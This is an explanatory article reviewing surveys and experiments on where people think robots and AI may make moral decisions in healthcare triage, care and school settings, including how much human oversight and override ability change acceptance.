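# Where people draw moral boundaries for robots' decisions in care, triage and schools

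## What does it mean for a robot to make a moral decision?

A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts in them. Some hospitals, care homes and schools already use robots, mostly to fetch things, guide visitors, give reminders or keep people company. A few of the jobs that staff could give them next would directly affect someone's safety, treatment or dignity. For about a decade, psychologists and robotics researchers have asked ordinary people which decisions in such jobs a robot may make and which should stay with a human. The answers are hard to compare because the robot gives advice in some studies and acts alone in others. The questions also differ, since some are about whether a robot should have had a decision at all and others are about whether it decided well.

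In a hypothetical case, a young woman and an elderly man, both plainly unwell, are waiting in a crowded emergency department at night. The only doctor is busy with a third patient and will have to see one of the two first. A robot in the waiting room can talk to the patients, take their temperature and read their records.

### How much authority the robot has

Suppose the doctor has already seen both patients and tells the robot to bring the man to a treatment room. The robot is then only carrying out a human's decision, but engineers would call it autonomous if it steers around trolleys and relatives on its own. Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, reviewed 70 studies of socially assistive robots, which help people mainly by talking, prompting, informing or keeping company. They classed a robot as fully autonomous if it chose each of its own actions, even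 where a human had set the task. By that standard, the robot that fetches the man is fully autonomous, but the doctor made the moral decision.

The robot can still do harm, for example by mixing up two names and sending in the wrong patient. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) call a machine an implicit moral machine if its programming contains no moral values but its mistakes can hurt people. Its performance matters most, meaning how many mistakes it makes and whether they fall more heavily on some groups than on others. An explicit moral machine, in their terms, has to resolve moral dilemmas, either as its main job or because it runs into them. The robot in the waiting room can become one as soon as it ranks the two patients itself.

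The robot might rank the patients only as advice, recommending that the man go first and leaving the decision to the doctor. But a recommendation can strongly influence a doctor who is tired and has not yet looked at either patient. So the moral question is partly about that influence, and about whether the doctor has the time and information to disagree.

Under human review, the robot decides first, and a human can change the result before it takes effect. Delegation in the strict sense, giving a machine the authority to decide, begins here. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, uses a ten-point scale of automation that shows how this differs from advice. At level 4, the robot proposes an action and the human is free to choose another. At level 6, the robot goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If a doctor in the emergency department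 does nothing, both patients keep waiting at level 4, but at level 6 the robot's choice takes effect.

The main moral question then becomes whether a person really reviews the decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents (2025)*, which classifies software agents by their user's role, lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for agents whose user mostly just approves. Some designers therefore restrict what the machine may decide before a human reviews the case. *AllotNet (2026)* describes software that ranks households for humanitarian aid and may build a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". A hospital could adopt a similar rule that lets a robot move a patient up the list but allows only a nurse or doctor to send one home. The developers of the aid software do not regard human oversight as a guarantee either.

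Last, the robot might decide alone. It ranks the patients and calls the man's name, and the doctor finds out afterwards from a log. No human made the decision or could have stopped it, and it is much less clear who owes the woman an explanation.

Real systems mix these arrangements. For clinical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan and do; what its software can recommend; how far the work proceeds without human input; and who approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable. This seems like good advice for opinion research too, because a respondent who reads only "autonomous triage robot" has to guess who can overrule it.

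### May it decide, did it decide rightly, and who is to blame?

Suppose the robot alone decided to send the man in first. A researcher can ask whether a robot may make this decision at all (permissibility), whether the decision was right, or who deserves blame if the woman comes to harm.

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2022), use an analogy to explain why people may think someone shouldn't make a moral decision and still not judge them harshly for making it. There are many moral decisions a child shouldn't make, yet people would probably be lenient with a child who had to make one and caused harm. If a nine-year-old took the robot's place in the waiting room, hardly anyone would say the child should choose between the patients. If the child chose badly, most people would want to know which adult had walked away rather than be angry with the child.

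A respondent may likewise think the robot should not make the decision, for any number of reasons, including mind perception (how far people credit something with thinking and feeling), and still agree that the man was the right patient to treat first. That respondent may also put all the blame on the manager who left a robot in charge. Conversely, a respondent may think the doctor had every right to decide but is to blame for deciding carelessly. A study that finds people harsh or lenient towards a robot's decision therefore does not show whether they would allow robots to decide.

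Psychologists have not always separated these questions. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, sorts what psychologists have measured as moral judgments into four classes: evaluations (good or bad), norm judgments (permitted, required, forbidden), judgments of wrongness, and blame. Norm judgments usually concern future actions and guide them. Judgments of wrongness depend on the agent's reasons, so a father who hurts his daughter does no wrong if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Blame can also depend on luck. If the woman died an hour later of something no earlier treatment would have prevented, some people might blame the robot more than if she had recovered, even though its decision would be the same.

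The words "permissible" and "responsible" are easy to misread. In much of moral psychology, "permissible" describes an act, such as diverting a runaway train, and doesn't specify who may decide on it. "Responsible" is more ambiguous. Malle lists causing something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions and deserving blame among its meanings, and notes that researchers in his field have almost entirely dropped the term. If researchers ask whether the robot is responsible for the two patients, the answers could be about any of these.

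Whether a robot may decide also depends on the effects of letting it decide regularly, more than on any single decision. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Arnold and Scheutz distinguish the best decision for a team from the best method for reaching good decisions over time. In their example, a flood rescue team debates whom to help first while its robot has information that contradicts what its human teammates report. Even if a robot would pick the right patient tonight, a hospital might have good reason not to let it pick every night, for instance because the nurses would lose the skill.

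### Urgency triage and scarcity triage

"Triage" covers two morally different tasks. In urgency triage, staff rank patients by how soon they need care, so a patient with chest pain goes before one with a broken wrist. In scarcity triage, staff choose who gets care when there isn't enough for everyone who needs it, such as when two patients need a ventilator and the hospital has only one left.

Ranking patients by urgency rests largely on medical facts, and a doctor can check the robot's ranking against them. Medical facts alone can't settle who should get the last ventilator, because someone has to decide how much age, the chance of recovery or the time already spent waiting should count. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, psychological research on explicit moral machines has mostly dealt with dilemmas of this kind, where a scarce resource goes to some people at the expense of others.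 One of their examples is existing software that arranges kidney exchanges among patients whose willing donors do not match them. The software is designed to find donors for as many patients as possible, but it also takes into account their age, how long they have been registered, how far they would have to travel and how likely they are to find a donor elsewhere.

The two tasks can overlap. When beds are short, the patient ranked second for urgency may deteriorate before one comes free, in which case the ranking has in effect decided who gets care. The rule in *AllotNet* has a similar weakness, since a household far enough down the queue may get nothing even though no machine rejected it.

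Questions to the public can blur the line as well. *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (Mital, Gnisa et al., 2026) describes an exhibit in Karlsruhe, Germany, with posters of four dilemmas. On the hospital poster, a young woman and an elderly man urgently need care during a pandemic, and resources are scarce. Visitors had to say whether a NAO robot should quickly decide for the nursing staff who gets treated first, or wait for a doctor. The word "first" implies that the other patient will be treated later, but with scarce resources that may not happen. The poster also had no option for a robot that only recommends, or for one whose choice a nurse can reverse.

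### Pepper and NAO

Two robots, NAO and Pepper, often appear in this research. Both originally came from the French company Aldebaran. NAO is about 58 centimetres tall, a little above an adult's knee, and weighs between five and six kilograms. It can walk on two legs, talk, gesture, and hold a small, light object. Pepper is about 1.2 metres tall, roughly the height of a seven-year-old, and weighs nearly 30 kilograms. It rolls on a wheeled base, has a touchscreen on its chest, and uses its arms and hands mostly to gesture.

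In the emergency department, either robot could greet the two patients, ask about their symptoms and call out a name, but neither could lift the man onto a bed or treat him. The robot's power over the patients would come from staff acting on what it said, so triage is a fairly pure test of whether people will let a robot decide. The Karlsruhe posters proposed that NAO separate two fighting children and that Pepper stop a child who has run into the road. Those jobs also require strength or speed, and NAO weighs much less than a schoolchild.

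Respondents often do not know what the robots they are judging can do. Mital and colleagues illustrated their posters with AI-generated images and did not tell visitors beforehand about the robots' abilities, so visitors had to judge by shape, name and setting. Some may have pictured a much more capable machine.

### How researchers measure the boundary

The simplest instrument is a survey item, such as "A robot should be allowed to decide which patient a hospital treats first", with a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Asking a representative sample gives an estimate of how many people in one country held a view in one year. It is harder to know what respondents had in mind, especially since many surveys ask about "AI" or "computer programs" without mentioning a body. Small changes in wording also matter. Malle points to a well-studied effect in survey research that shows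 ordinary people do not treat "permissible" and "not forbidden" as equivalent, although the two are equivalent in logic.

The position people answer from also matters. For self-driving cars, Bonnefon and colleagues note that results can depend on whether researchers ask what the car should do, what people would want as its passengers, or what they would choose without knowing which road user they will be. The man in the waiting room, his daughter, and a taxpayer who may one day be either patient could also give three different answers about the robot.

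A vignette experiment varies the details of a short written scenario. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read that a nurse sent the man in first, and the other half read that a robot did. Everything else stays the same, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from the change of agent. Laakasuo and colleagues ran four such experiments, with a total of 2,150 participants, in which a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to forcibly medicate a patient. Later experiments also varied how competent the nurse seemed, whether the patient lived or died afterwards, and whether the supervision was fully automated.

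Vignettes are the best of these tools for showing what changes people's judgments, but each added detail multiplies the number of versions to test. Two agents (nurse or robot), four levels of authority and two kinds of triage make sixteen versions of the emergency department vignette, and at a hundred respondents per version a researcher needs 1,600 people. The Moral Machine experiment, an online study of whom a self-driving car should save, covered nine possible priorities, which produced millions of possible scenarios. It could explore them only because it went viral. Vignettes also tend to be simpler than real life. The text can state that the man will die without treatment, whereas a real robot would have only a probability, and some test results would be missing.

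Open comments show reasons that researchers did not think to offer as options. In Karlsruhe, Mital and colleagues invited visitors to write the consequences they foresaw on sticky notes, in a colour that matched their choice. Visitors left 65 notes across the four dilemmas, but many wrote broader reflections, questions or dilemmas of their own instead. They also used the colours inconsistently, so the researchers could not reliably count how many chose each option. The researchers collected no ages or other demographic details, and with no staff at the boards they could not ask anyone what a note meant, as an interviewer could. In 2017 and 2018, before their experiments, Laakasuo and colleagues had an anthropologist interview 30 residents of nine homes for the elderly in southern Finland about nursing robots. Interviews with 30 people can show which worries exist among the elderly, but not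 how common they are.

All of these methods record what people say about a robot they are only imagining. *Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's The Robot’s Moral Compass?* describes a plan for a real Pepper robot to show passers-by short, still hypothetical dilemmas on its display and ask "What should I do?"

Researchers can observe what people do when a robot tells them something or acts on them. This can reveal a gap between what people say and what they do, but behaviour can be ambiguous. A patient who goes where the robot points may be obeying it, or may be too ill to argue. In many studies a hidden person controls some or all of the robot, a technique called Wizard of Oz, and Maure and Bruno report the objection that participants are then dealing with another human through a machine. Most such studies are also short, and Arnold and Scheutz argue that a single laboratory visit cannot show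 how trust or dependence develops. They add that it would be unethical to experiment on the vulnerable people whom robots are supposed to support. Hospitals will not let a robot choose between two real patients so that researchers can study the families' reactions, which leaves simulations, lower-stakes decisions and systems already in use.

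## Which decisions do people keep for humans, and which do they hand over?

Researchers can see roughly where people draw the boundary by asking them the same question about many tasks. The newest surveys of this kind are American and concern healthcare. The pollsters asked about "AI", which most respondents probably picture as software on a doctor's computer, so the answers apply to robots only indirectly. Researchers in a 2022 European survey showed people pictures of robots and asked about those.

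### Eight healthcare tasks in the United States

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults about eight things AI might do in healthcare. For each task, respondents could say that they were open to AI doing it on its own, that they were open to it if a human does a final review, or that they were not open to it. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* gives the results, here in per cent:

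| Task | AI on its own | AI with a final human review | Open to AI either way | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation for a patient | 26 | 52 | 78 | 12 |
| Appointment scheduling | 29 | 44 | 73 | 18 |
| Prescription refills | 17 | 53 | 70 | 21 |
| Notes during an appointment | 13 | 56 | 69 | 23 |
| Analysis of medical scans | 6 | 60 | 66 | 26 |
| Explanation of lab results | 8 | 53 | 61 | 31 |
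| Diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 50 | 41 |
| Decision on an insurance claim | 5 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The remaining 8 to 11% chose none of the three answers. Diagnosis ranks second to last and insurance claims rank last. Claims are also the only task for which more people reject AI altogether than accept it with human review.

Adding human review raises acceptance of AI far more than changing the task does. Only 3% of respondents would let AI make a diagnosis on its own, but another 47% would accept it if a human did the final check. Even for scheduling, where a mistake usually causes no more than a wasted trip, 29% would let AI act alone and another 44% would accept it with human review. So people can't want a human check purely because of the decision's moral weight. Some may expect software to make mistakes. Human review was also the middle of three answers, which is an easy choice for anyone without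 a firm view.

In Pew's wording, the AI does the task first and a person checks the result, which is human review rather than an advisory role for the AI. The wording doesn't specify who that person is or how long they spend on each case. Respondents also had no way to say they would accept AI only as an adviser to a doctor who decides.

People are warier when the question is about their own doctor. In the same survey, 30% said they were comfortable with AI in their own care for things like diagnoses and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable and 10% were not sure. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) puts the comfortable share at about one in four. In an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 US adults, 39% were comfortable and 60% were uncomfortable (summarised in IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare*, 2023). The drop from 39% to 30% doesn't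 show that Americans have turned against medical AI, because the uncomfortable share is the same in both surveys. The earlier answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for people who were not sure, so some of those who said they were comfortable might have chosen "not sure" if they could.

Many people seem willing to let AI read their scans as long as nobody hides it from them. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Patients want a say over AI in their care* reports that 81% of Pew's 2026 respondents wanted their healthcare provider to tell them when AI analyses scans. The share was the same for diagnoses, although far fewer people reject AI for scans than for diagnoses. For scheduling it was 56%, and Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that a third felt no need to be told about that use. Respondents were also asked about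 their influence over whether AI plays a part in their care, and 63% wanted more say, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

### The power to overrule

The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America asked US adults about AI making medical decisions with and without a doctor's oversight. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that 56% of the 5,330 respondents would feel comfortable letting AI decide on their diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could overrule it. Only 9% would want AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, likewise attributes most of AI's appeal to doctors' oversight.

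Gallup's 56% is nearly twice the 30% who told Pew a few months earlier that they were comfortable with a doctor using AI, even though Gallup's question gave AI a larger role by having it make the decision. The most likely explanation is that Gallup's question included an override and Pew's did not. The surveys may also differ in their samples and answer options, which could explain part of the gap.

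Gallup went on to ask about two specific tasks under three arrangements. The figures are the percentages who would be comfortable:

| Task | AI decides, a doctor can override | A doctor decides with some help from AI | No doctor involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing medical images | 53 | 52 | 13 |
| Deciding on medication | 49 | 45 | 11 |

These respondents hardly distinguished between a machine that advises a doctor and one that makes decisions a doctor can override, a difference that engineers and ethicists consider important. For medication, slightly more of them were comfortable with the machine that decides. They cared about whether a doctor was involved at all. This is convenient for hospitals but a little worrying, because someone who accepts AI decisions on the condition that a doctor can override them is probably picturing a doctor who looks at each one.

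The doctor would also need to know when to disagree with the AI. In a separate Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had any formal training on it.

University of Michigan researchers concluded that patients seem willing to embrace AI, especially when it performs at a high level, but are far more comfortable if the system around it includes oversight and human judgment (Michigan Medicine, *The algorithm will see you now*).

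Doctors seem to underestimate this willingness. Only 36% of them thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor can override, while 56% of patients were. Thompson calls this a gap of 20 percentage points, but that is misleading because one figure is a share of patients and the other is a share of doctors who believe that more than half of their patients are comfortable. If exactly 56% of every doctor's patients were comfortable, every doctor should have said so, and 64% did not. But a doctor whose patients are somewhat more sceptical than average would have been right to answer no, because 56% is only just a majority. The surveys show that doctors lean towards pessimism, but not how much they misjudge their own patients.

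### Twenty-six jobs for a care robot in Europe

Aymerich-Franch and Gómez (2024), in *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, surveyed 1,092 residents of 20 European countries between March and July 2022. Respondents saw pictures of eight robots, including Pepper and NAO, and then read a list of 26 functions that socially assistive robots already perform somewhere, such as delivery, disinfection, translation, companionship and monitoring patients. For each function, they rated how much they agreed that European policymakers should support and promote robots that perform it, from 1 (totally disagree) to 4 (totally agree).

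The two lowest-rated functions were measuring vital signs so that the robot itself can give a preliminary diagnosis or do urgency triage, and barring people from a building if they threaten public health (for example, because they have a fever) or break a rule such as a mask requirement. Five more functions also averaged below 3: motivational conversation with hospital patients, expressing and interpreting emotions, touch for emotional support, explaining a patient's condition and possible treatments, and collecting patients' symptoms when they arrive. The other 19 averaged 3 or more.

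Aymerich-Franch and Gómez call any average below 3 a negative evaluation. That is a strict standard, because 3 means "somewhat agree" and the midpoint of the scale is 2.5. An average of 2.9 would count as negative even though it would mean mild support. The results are safer to read as a ranking than as a list of things Europeans reject.

Respondents also rated how much each function threatens six things the researchers associate with trustworthy robots, such as privacy and safety. No median rating was above 3 ("medium") on a scale from 1 to 5. Privacy was the most frequent concern, with a median of 3 for eight functions. Only triage and barring entry had a median of 3 for human autonomy, and only barring entry had one for fairness and non-discrimination.

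The researchers then listed six healthcare roles and described each in two versions. In one, the robot assists a human. In the other, it performs the tasks of that role by itself. The averages, again on a scale from 1 to 4, were:

| Role | Assists the human | Does the job by itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist in a healthcare centre | 3.51 | 2.79 | 0.72 |
| Nurse in a hospital | 3.36 | 2.22 | 1.14 |
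| Caregiver in an elderly care centre | 3.29 | 2.19 | 1.10 |
| Caregiver in a private home | 3.25 | 2.23 | 1.02 |
| Doctor in a hospital | 3.11 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| Psychotherapist | 2.96 | 1.82 | 1.14 |

Even the least popular assistant role, helping a psychotherapist, scored higher than a robot working alone as a receptionist. The difference between assisting and working alone was largest for doctors. Every solo role except receptionist scored below the midpoint, so respondents leaned towards rejecting robots in those roles.

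It is less clear what respondents were rejecting. A doctor's tasks include examining people, stitching wounds, breaking bad news and deciding on treatment, and a respondent who thinks a robot would be bad at the first three could give a low score for that reason alone. Some may have been thinking about jobs. The question also had no version in which the robot does the work and a human can overrule it, an arrangement about half of Gallup's respondents would accept.

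The triage item has a similar problem. It combines triage with preliminary diagnosis, so nobody can tell whether people objected to triage, diagnosis or the combination. The survey also took place soon after the worst of the pandemic, so some people who disliked the idea of a robot enforcing a mask rule at the door may have disliked the rule itself.

The sample was far from representative of Europe. The average age was 27.9, and only 17 of the 1,092 respondents were 55 or older. Respondents took part online and in English, and many came from Italy, Portugal and Poland. More than a third had a background in computer science, engineering or robotics, and nearly three-quarters had a fairly positive view of robots in general. If this group hesitates to let robots do triage, older and less technical Europeans may well hesitate more, but the survey can't confirm that.

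### What Americans said before chatbots

*Surveying Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Beets, Newman and colleagues, 2023) compiles 11 national surveys, the oldest from 2014. That year, 65% of 1,001 Americans told Pew it would be a change for the worse if lifelike robots became the main caregivers for older people and people in poor health, while 28% said it would be a change for the better.

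A year later, Monmouth University asked 1,005 Americans about robotic nurses that would diagnose situations and decide when to give medicine to bedridden patients. Again 65% called it a bad idea, and about three in ten called it a good one. This question comes closer to delegation than most, since the robot decides and the question doesn't mention a doctor who could step in.

In a 2016 poll of 1,021 Americans for the magazine *Vanity Fair* and the television programme *60 Minutes*, 44% said medicine would benefit most from advances in AI, more than chose any other field. But only 8% would have felt comfortable letting a computer with AI decide on their end-of-life care.

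Rojahn, Palu and colleagues (2023), in *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, found the same reluctance about more routine decisions when they surveyed 203 people in March 2021. Asked to choose between a human medical professional and a computer algorithm, 92.6% preferred the human for deciding which patients an emergency room should treat first, and 87.9% for deciding whether a patient should leave the hospital now. Yet most of the same people thought the human more likely to make culturally biased decisions, so it is hard to explain their answers as a preference for whoever they think will be fairest. They were about evenly split on whether they would trust their own doctor to use AI for a diagnosis. The sample was small, and a forced choice between human and machine tends to exaggerate the preference for either.

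In 2016, 8% of respondents would hand a medical decision entirely to a machine, compared with 9% in Gallup's 2026 survey. These figures can't establish a trend because one question was about the end of life and the other was about medical decisions in general. The 65% who rejected Monmouth's robotic nurse also can't be compared with the 49% in Gallup's survey who would accept AI medication decisions, because Gallup's scenario included a doctor who could override the AI and Monmouth's did not.

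### Who accepts more, and by how much

In the European survey, differences between groups were mostly tiny. Men were more positive than women about robots in healthcare. Based on the test statistic that Aymerich-Franch and Gómez report, a randomly chosen man would have a more positive attitude than a randomly chosen woman about 57 times in 100, with ties split evenly, compared with 50 if there were no difference. Older respondents were slightly less positive about healthcare robots, but the correlation was only −0.088, which means age can account for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. The sample included so few older people that the true relationship could easily be stronger.

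People who had already interacted with social robots were somewhat more positive about them, but prior interaction explains only about 1.5% of the variation in attitudes (a correlation of 0.121). Aymerich-Franch and Gómez suggest that familiarity makes people more accepting, though people who like robots may also seek them out. Respondents from Eastern Europe had the most positive attitudes towards healthcare robots, and those from Northern and Western Europe had the least. The researchers advise caution about this result, and they did not test which regions differed from each other.

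The type of patient also made a small difference. Respondents who considered the patients more vulnerable supported robots slightly less.

Some differences among Americans are larger. In Pew's 2026 survey, 65% of Asian adults were open to AI having some role in insurance claims, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults. For all eight tasks, people with more education and higher incomes were more open to AI than those with the least education and lowest incomes. For prescription refills, the figures were 86% of upper-income and 59% of lower-income adults. Pew did not establish why, but people who can easily see a doctor may expect AI to add to human care, while people who already struggle to get an appointment may expect it to replace the doctor.

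The ethnic pattern differed slightly in 2015, when 49% of Hispanic and 44% of Asian Americans liked the idea of Monmouth's robotic nurse, compared with 33% of Black and 27% of White Americans. The idea also appealed to more men (38%) than women (24%).

In 2022, younger Americans were more optimistic than older ones about AI in medicine, but by 2026 they were less optimistic. Among those under 30, the share who told Pew that AI would lead to better health outcomes for patients fell from 44% to 31%, while the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%. Among people aged 65 and over, the share expecting better outcomes rose from 34% to 42%. These answers are predictions about patients' health, so they don't show who would allow AI to decide. But they count against the common assumption that resistance to medical AI will fade as younger generations replace older ones.

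Handler and colleagues suggest that AI in healthcare may not divide Americans along the usual lines. That fits the European results better than it fits Pew's income gap. But the largest of these gaps, 27 points between income groups on prescription refills, is smaller than the gain from adding human review, which was at least 38 points on each of Pew's eight tasks.

### Authority and technical difficulty

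Respondents seem to mind most when a machine has authority over someone. This explanation fits their ranking of the tasks better than the idea that people keep the hardest jobs for humans because they expect machines to do them badly.

Finding a tumour on a scan takes much the same skill whether the software's output counts as an analysis or a diagnosis, but 26% of Pew's respondents reject AI for analysis and 41% reject it for diagnosis. Translating between a doctor and a frightened patient is difficult, and mistakes can be dangerous, yet only 12% reject AI for this. Checking an insurance claim against policy terms is often simpler, but 46% reject AI for that.

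The European ratings show the same pattern. Barring people with a fever was one of the two lowest-rated functions, even though a robot needs little more than a thermometer and a rule to do it. Monitoring patients and alerting staff averaged 3 or more, while triage averaged below 3. Both tasks require the robot to interpret signs of illness, but a monitoring robot leaves the decision to staff.

Americans also don't seem to think AI is especially bad at medicine. In Pew's survey, slightly more people expected AI to make diagnoses more accurate (29%) than less accurate (24%). They were much more pessimistic about the relationship between patients and doctors: 47% expected AI to make it worse, and 10% expected AI to make it better.

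If people object to AI having authority, the type of task should matter less when patients use the tool themselves. A quarter of Americans have used AI for health information, according to Gallup. TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to fill in healthcare experience gaps* reports that in a Sacred Heart University poll of 1,500 US adults, 41% were willing to use AI for health reminders, 39.6% for scheduling and 36.5% for help with reading their test results, a spread of under five points. In Pew's survey, where the AI could belong to the hospital, total acceptance was 12 points lower for explaining lab results than for scheduling. This difference is only a hint that authority matters, because the two surveys worded their questions so differently.

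None of the pollsters asked people how difficult they thought each task was, so difficulty may explain some of the ranking. Pew says that openness depends on what is at stake, and stakes and authority usually rise together. Insurance claims are also a poor test because many Americans may distrust insurers whether a person or a machine decides. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary each factor separately in vignettes, for instance by comparing a robot that does an easy task and has the final say with one that does a hard task but doesn't have the final say.

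Authority also can't explain why the Europeans gave low ratings to robots that offer motivational conversation or a comforting touch, because these robots decide nothing about the patient. People seem to have a separate objection to them that has more to do with feeling than with authority.

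## When do people want a robot to act at once?

Human review takes time. A doctor can look at a scan again an hour later, but there is no time to review a robot's decision to grab a child who has run in front of a car before it acts. Surveys about routine healthcare tasks are therefore a poor guide to what people want in emergencies. The exhibit in Karlsruhe and a series of experiments about a runaway mine train are more relevant, though both have serious weaknesses.

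### Four dilemmas in Karlsruhe

Mital and colleagues showed their posters at a five-day event in the centre of Karlsruhe, where the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology was presenting its research to the public. They had planned a walk from one dilemma to the next, but space was short, so they arranged everything in a circle around the visitors. Passers-by, including families and older people, answered as many dilemmas as they liked. Each poster offered two options:

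| Dilemma | Robot | The robot acts | The robot turns to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road at rush hour while the parents are occupied | Pepper | Stop the child immediately | Inform the parents |
| An elderly woman struggles to find change at a busy checkout | Pepper | Help her while she pays | Ask other customers to help |
| Two children start fighting at break, with no staff in sight | NAO | Separate the children immediately | Call a teacher |
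| A young woman and an elderly man urgently need care in a pandemic, and resources are scarce | NAO | Decide quickly for the nursing staff | Wait for a doctor |

Support for acting at once was clearest in the traffic dilemma, where many visitors wrote that the robot should stop the child immediately. They stressed the danger and the lack of time, and put saving a life ahead of property damage and the parents' responsibility for their child.

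Visitors were more hesitant about the playground. Mital and colleagues describe the scene as children "roughhousing", although the poster said a fight had begun, so some visitors may have doubted that it was serious. Visitors suggested that the robot watch, give a spoken warning or fetch an adult, but only the last was an option on the poster. Mital and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on the level of risk and on whether people think the robot can interpret what it sees. This doubt about interpretation is likely to come up with robots in real schools too.

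The hospital dilemma drew the most varied answers. Some visitors insisted that all lives are equal and that the robot should try to save both patients, which amounts to rejecting the poster's premise that resources were scarce. Others asked who decides what a person is worth, and whether anyone can delegate such a choice. Several thought a robot should have no authority here because they saw life-and-death choices as inherently human.

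A few visitors proposed criteria for choosing between the patients, such as their contribution to society or their role in a family. Mital and colleagues read this as a sign of hidden rankings of people. These visitors would not necessarily let a robot choose, because someone can believe that a parent of small children should go first and still want a doctor to decide.

In the notes on all four dilemmas, some visitors also worried that people who rely on robots would become passive or "lazy", lose the ability to solve problems themselves and stop feeling obliged to help each other. Others welcomed robots as a support for people who are overloaded, disabled or under stress. Mital and colleagues don't discuss the checkout separately, but both reactions fit it. The woman is in no danger, and a robot could probably help her count coins without doing any harm, but the customers behind her might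 lose the habit of helping. That worry is much weaker in the traffic dilemma, since hardly anyone would let a car hit a child to keep parents attentive.

### How much 65 notes can show

The notes are useful for understanding visitors' reasons, but without vote counts or demographic data, they can't show how common any of these views is in Karlsruhe, let alone in Germany. There were only about 16 notes per dilemma, so when Mital and colleagues report that "many" visitors wanted the robot to stop the child, they may mean fewer than a dozen people. Visitors could also discuss the dilemmas with their companions and read the notes already on the boards, so the notes are not independent opinions.

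The traffic dilemma is also one-sided. The alternative was to inform the parents and let them decide, but the car would have reached the child before they had decided. Most people would also want a passing stranger to grab the child. The answers show that visitors didn't regard being a robot as a reason to hold back, but they are weak evidence that visitors trust robots.

The four dilemmas differ in more than urgency. In two of them the robot uses physical force on a child, in one it handles a stranger's shopping, and in one it makes a choice that staff will carry out. Only the hospital dilemma requires the robot to put one person's needs ahead of another's. The contrast between emergencies and ambiguous situations is a plausible reading of the notes, but other differences between the posters could have produced the same pattern.

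The choice of robot is one of those differences. Pepper appeared in the road and checkout dilemmas, while NAO, the smaller robot, appeared in the playground and hospital dilemmas, where visitors were most reluctant. Mital and colleagues write in their abstract that the robot's specific body helped to shape what visitors expected of it. But they report in their findings that the notes did not distinguish between the two robots, and that they therefore compared the scenarios instead. The findings describe the actual notes, so the claim in the abstract has no support. Even if visitors had written differently about NAO and Pepper, the reason could have been the situation rather than the robot.

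### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

Another way to learn whether people want a robot to act is to measure how much they blame it for not acting. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz (2016) gave 633 online participants a story set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. Someone inspecting the rails can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Depending on the version, the inspector is a repairman, an advanced repair robot or an AI without a body, and either switches the train or leaves it alone. Participants rated on a slider how much blame the inspector deserved.

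Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the experiment in Japan. They then ran a variant in Japan and the United States at the same time, in which the inspector can stop the train by opening a chute, but a miner falls through it and dies. Malle and Scheutz had used a similar story in one of their American experiments. The table gives the average blame in both sets of studies. Where the story had pictures, the robot ratings are for a robot that looked like a machine.

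| Year, country and story | Human acts | Human does not act | Robot acts | Robot does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, US, switch, with pictures | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| 2016, US, chute, with pictures | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| 2016, US, chute, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 2021, Japan, switch, text only | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| 2021, Japan and US, chute, text only | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

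In every row, people blame the human much more for sacrificing the one miner than for letting the four die. For the robot, that gap is smaller, absent or reversed. The pattern looks robust, but the robot gets more blame for waiting than for acting only in the first two rows. In the 2021 studies, it still gets more blame for killing one miner to save four than for doing nothing. People are less willing to excuse the robot than the human for not making the sacrifice, but the results don't clearly show that they want the robot to make it.

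The robot's blame scores are lower in the American studies of 2016 partly because many people there refused to blame a machine. In the first experiment, more than a third of participants rejected artificial agents as targets of blame, saying, for example, that the programmers were responsible, and these participants often set the blame slider to zero. Komatsu and colleagues left such participants out of their analysis. In their data, the robot and the human get about the same blame for acting and differ only in how much they are blamed for doing nothing.

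Komatsu and colleagues suggest that this difference may have more to do with humans than with robots. People can imagine how hard it is to cause a man's death, so they forgive a repairman who can't bring himself to do it. They may find no similar excuse for a robot. If so, people might sympathize more with an onlooker who freezes when a child runs into the road than with a robot that does the same.

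The effect is small and doesn't always appear. Malle and Scheutz did not find it in a further experiment with 941 participants. In their first experiment, it disappeared when the wording was changed to say that the inspector would direct the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto the side rail. In 2021 it was not statistically significant among the Americans alone, although it was about as strong in both countries among people who had said beforehand that the sacrifice was permissible. Komatsu and colleagues also cite a series of American studies, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which the average effect was small.

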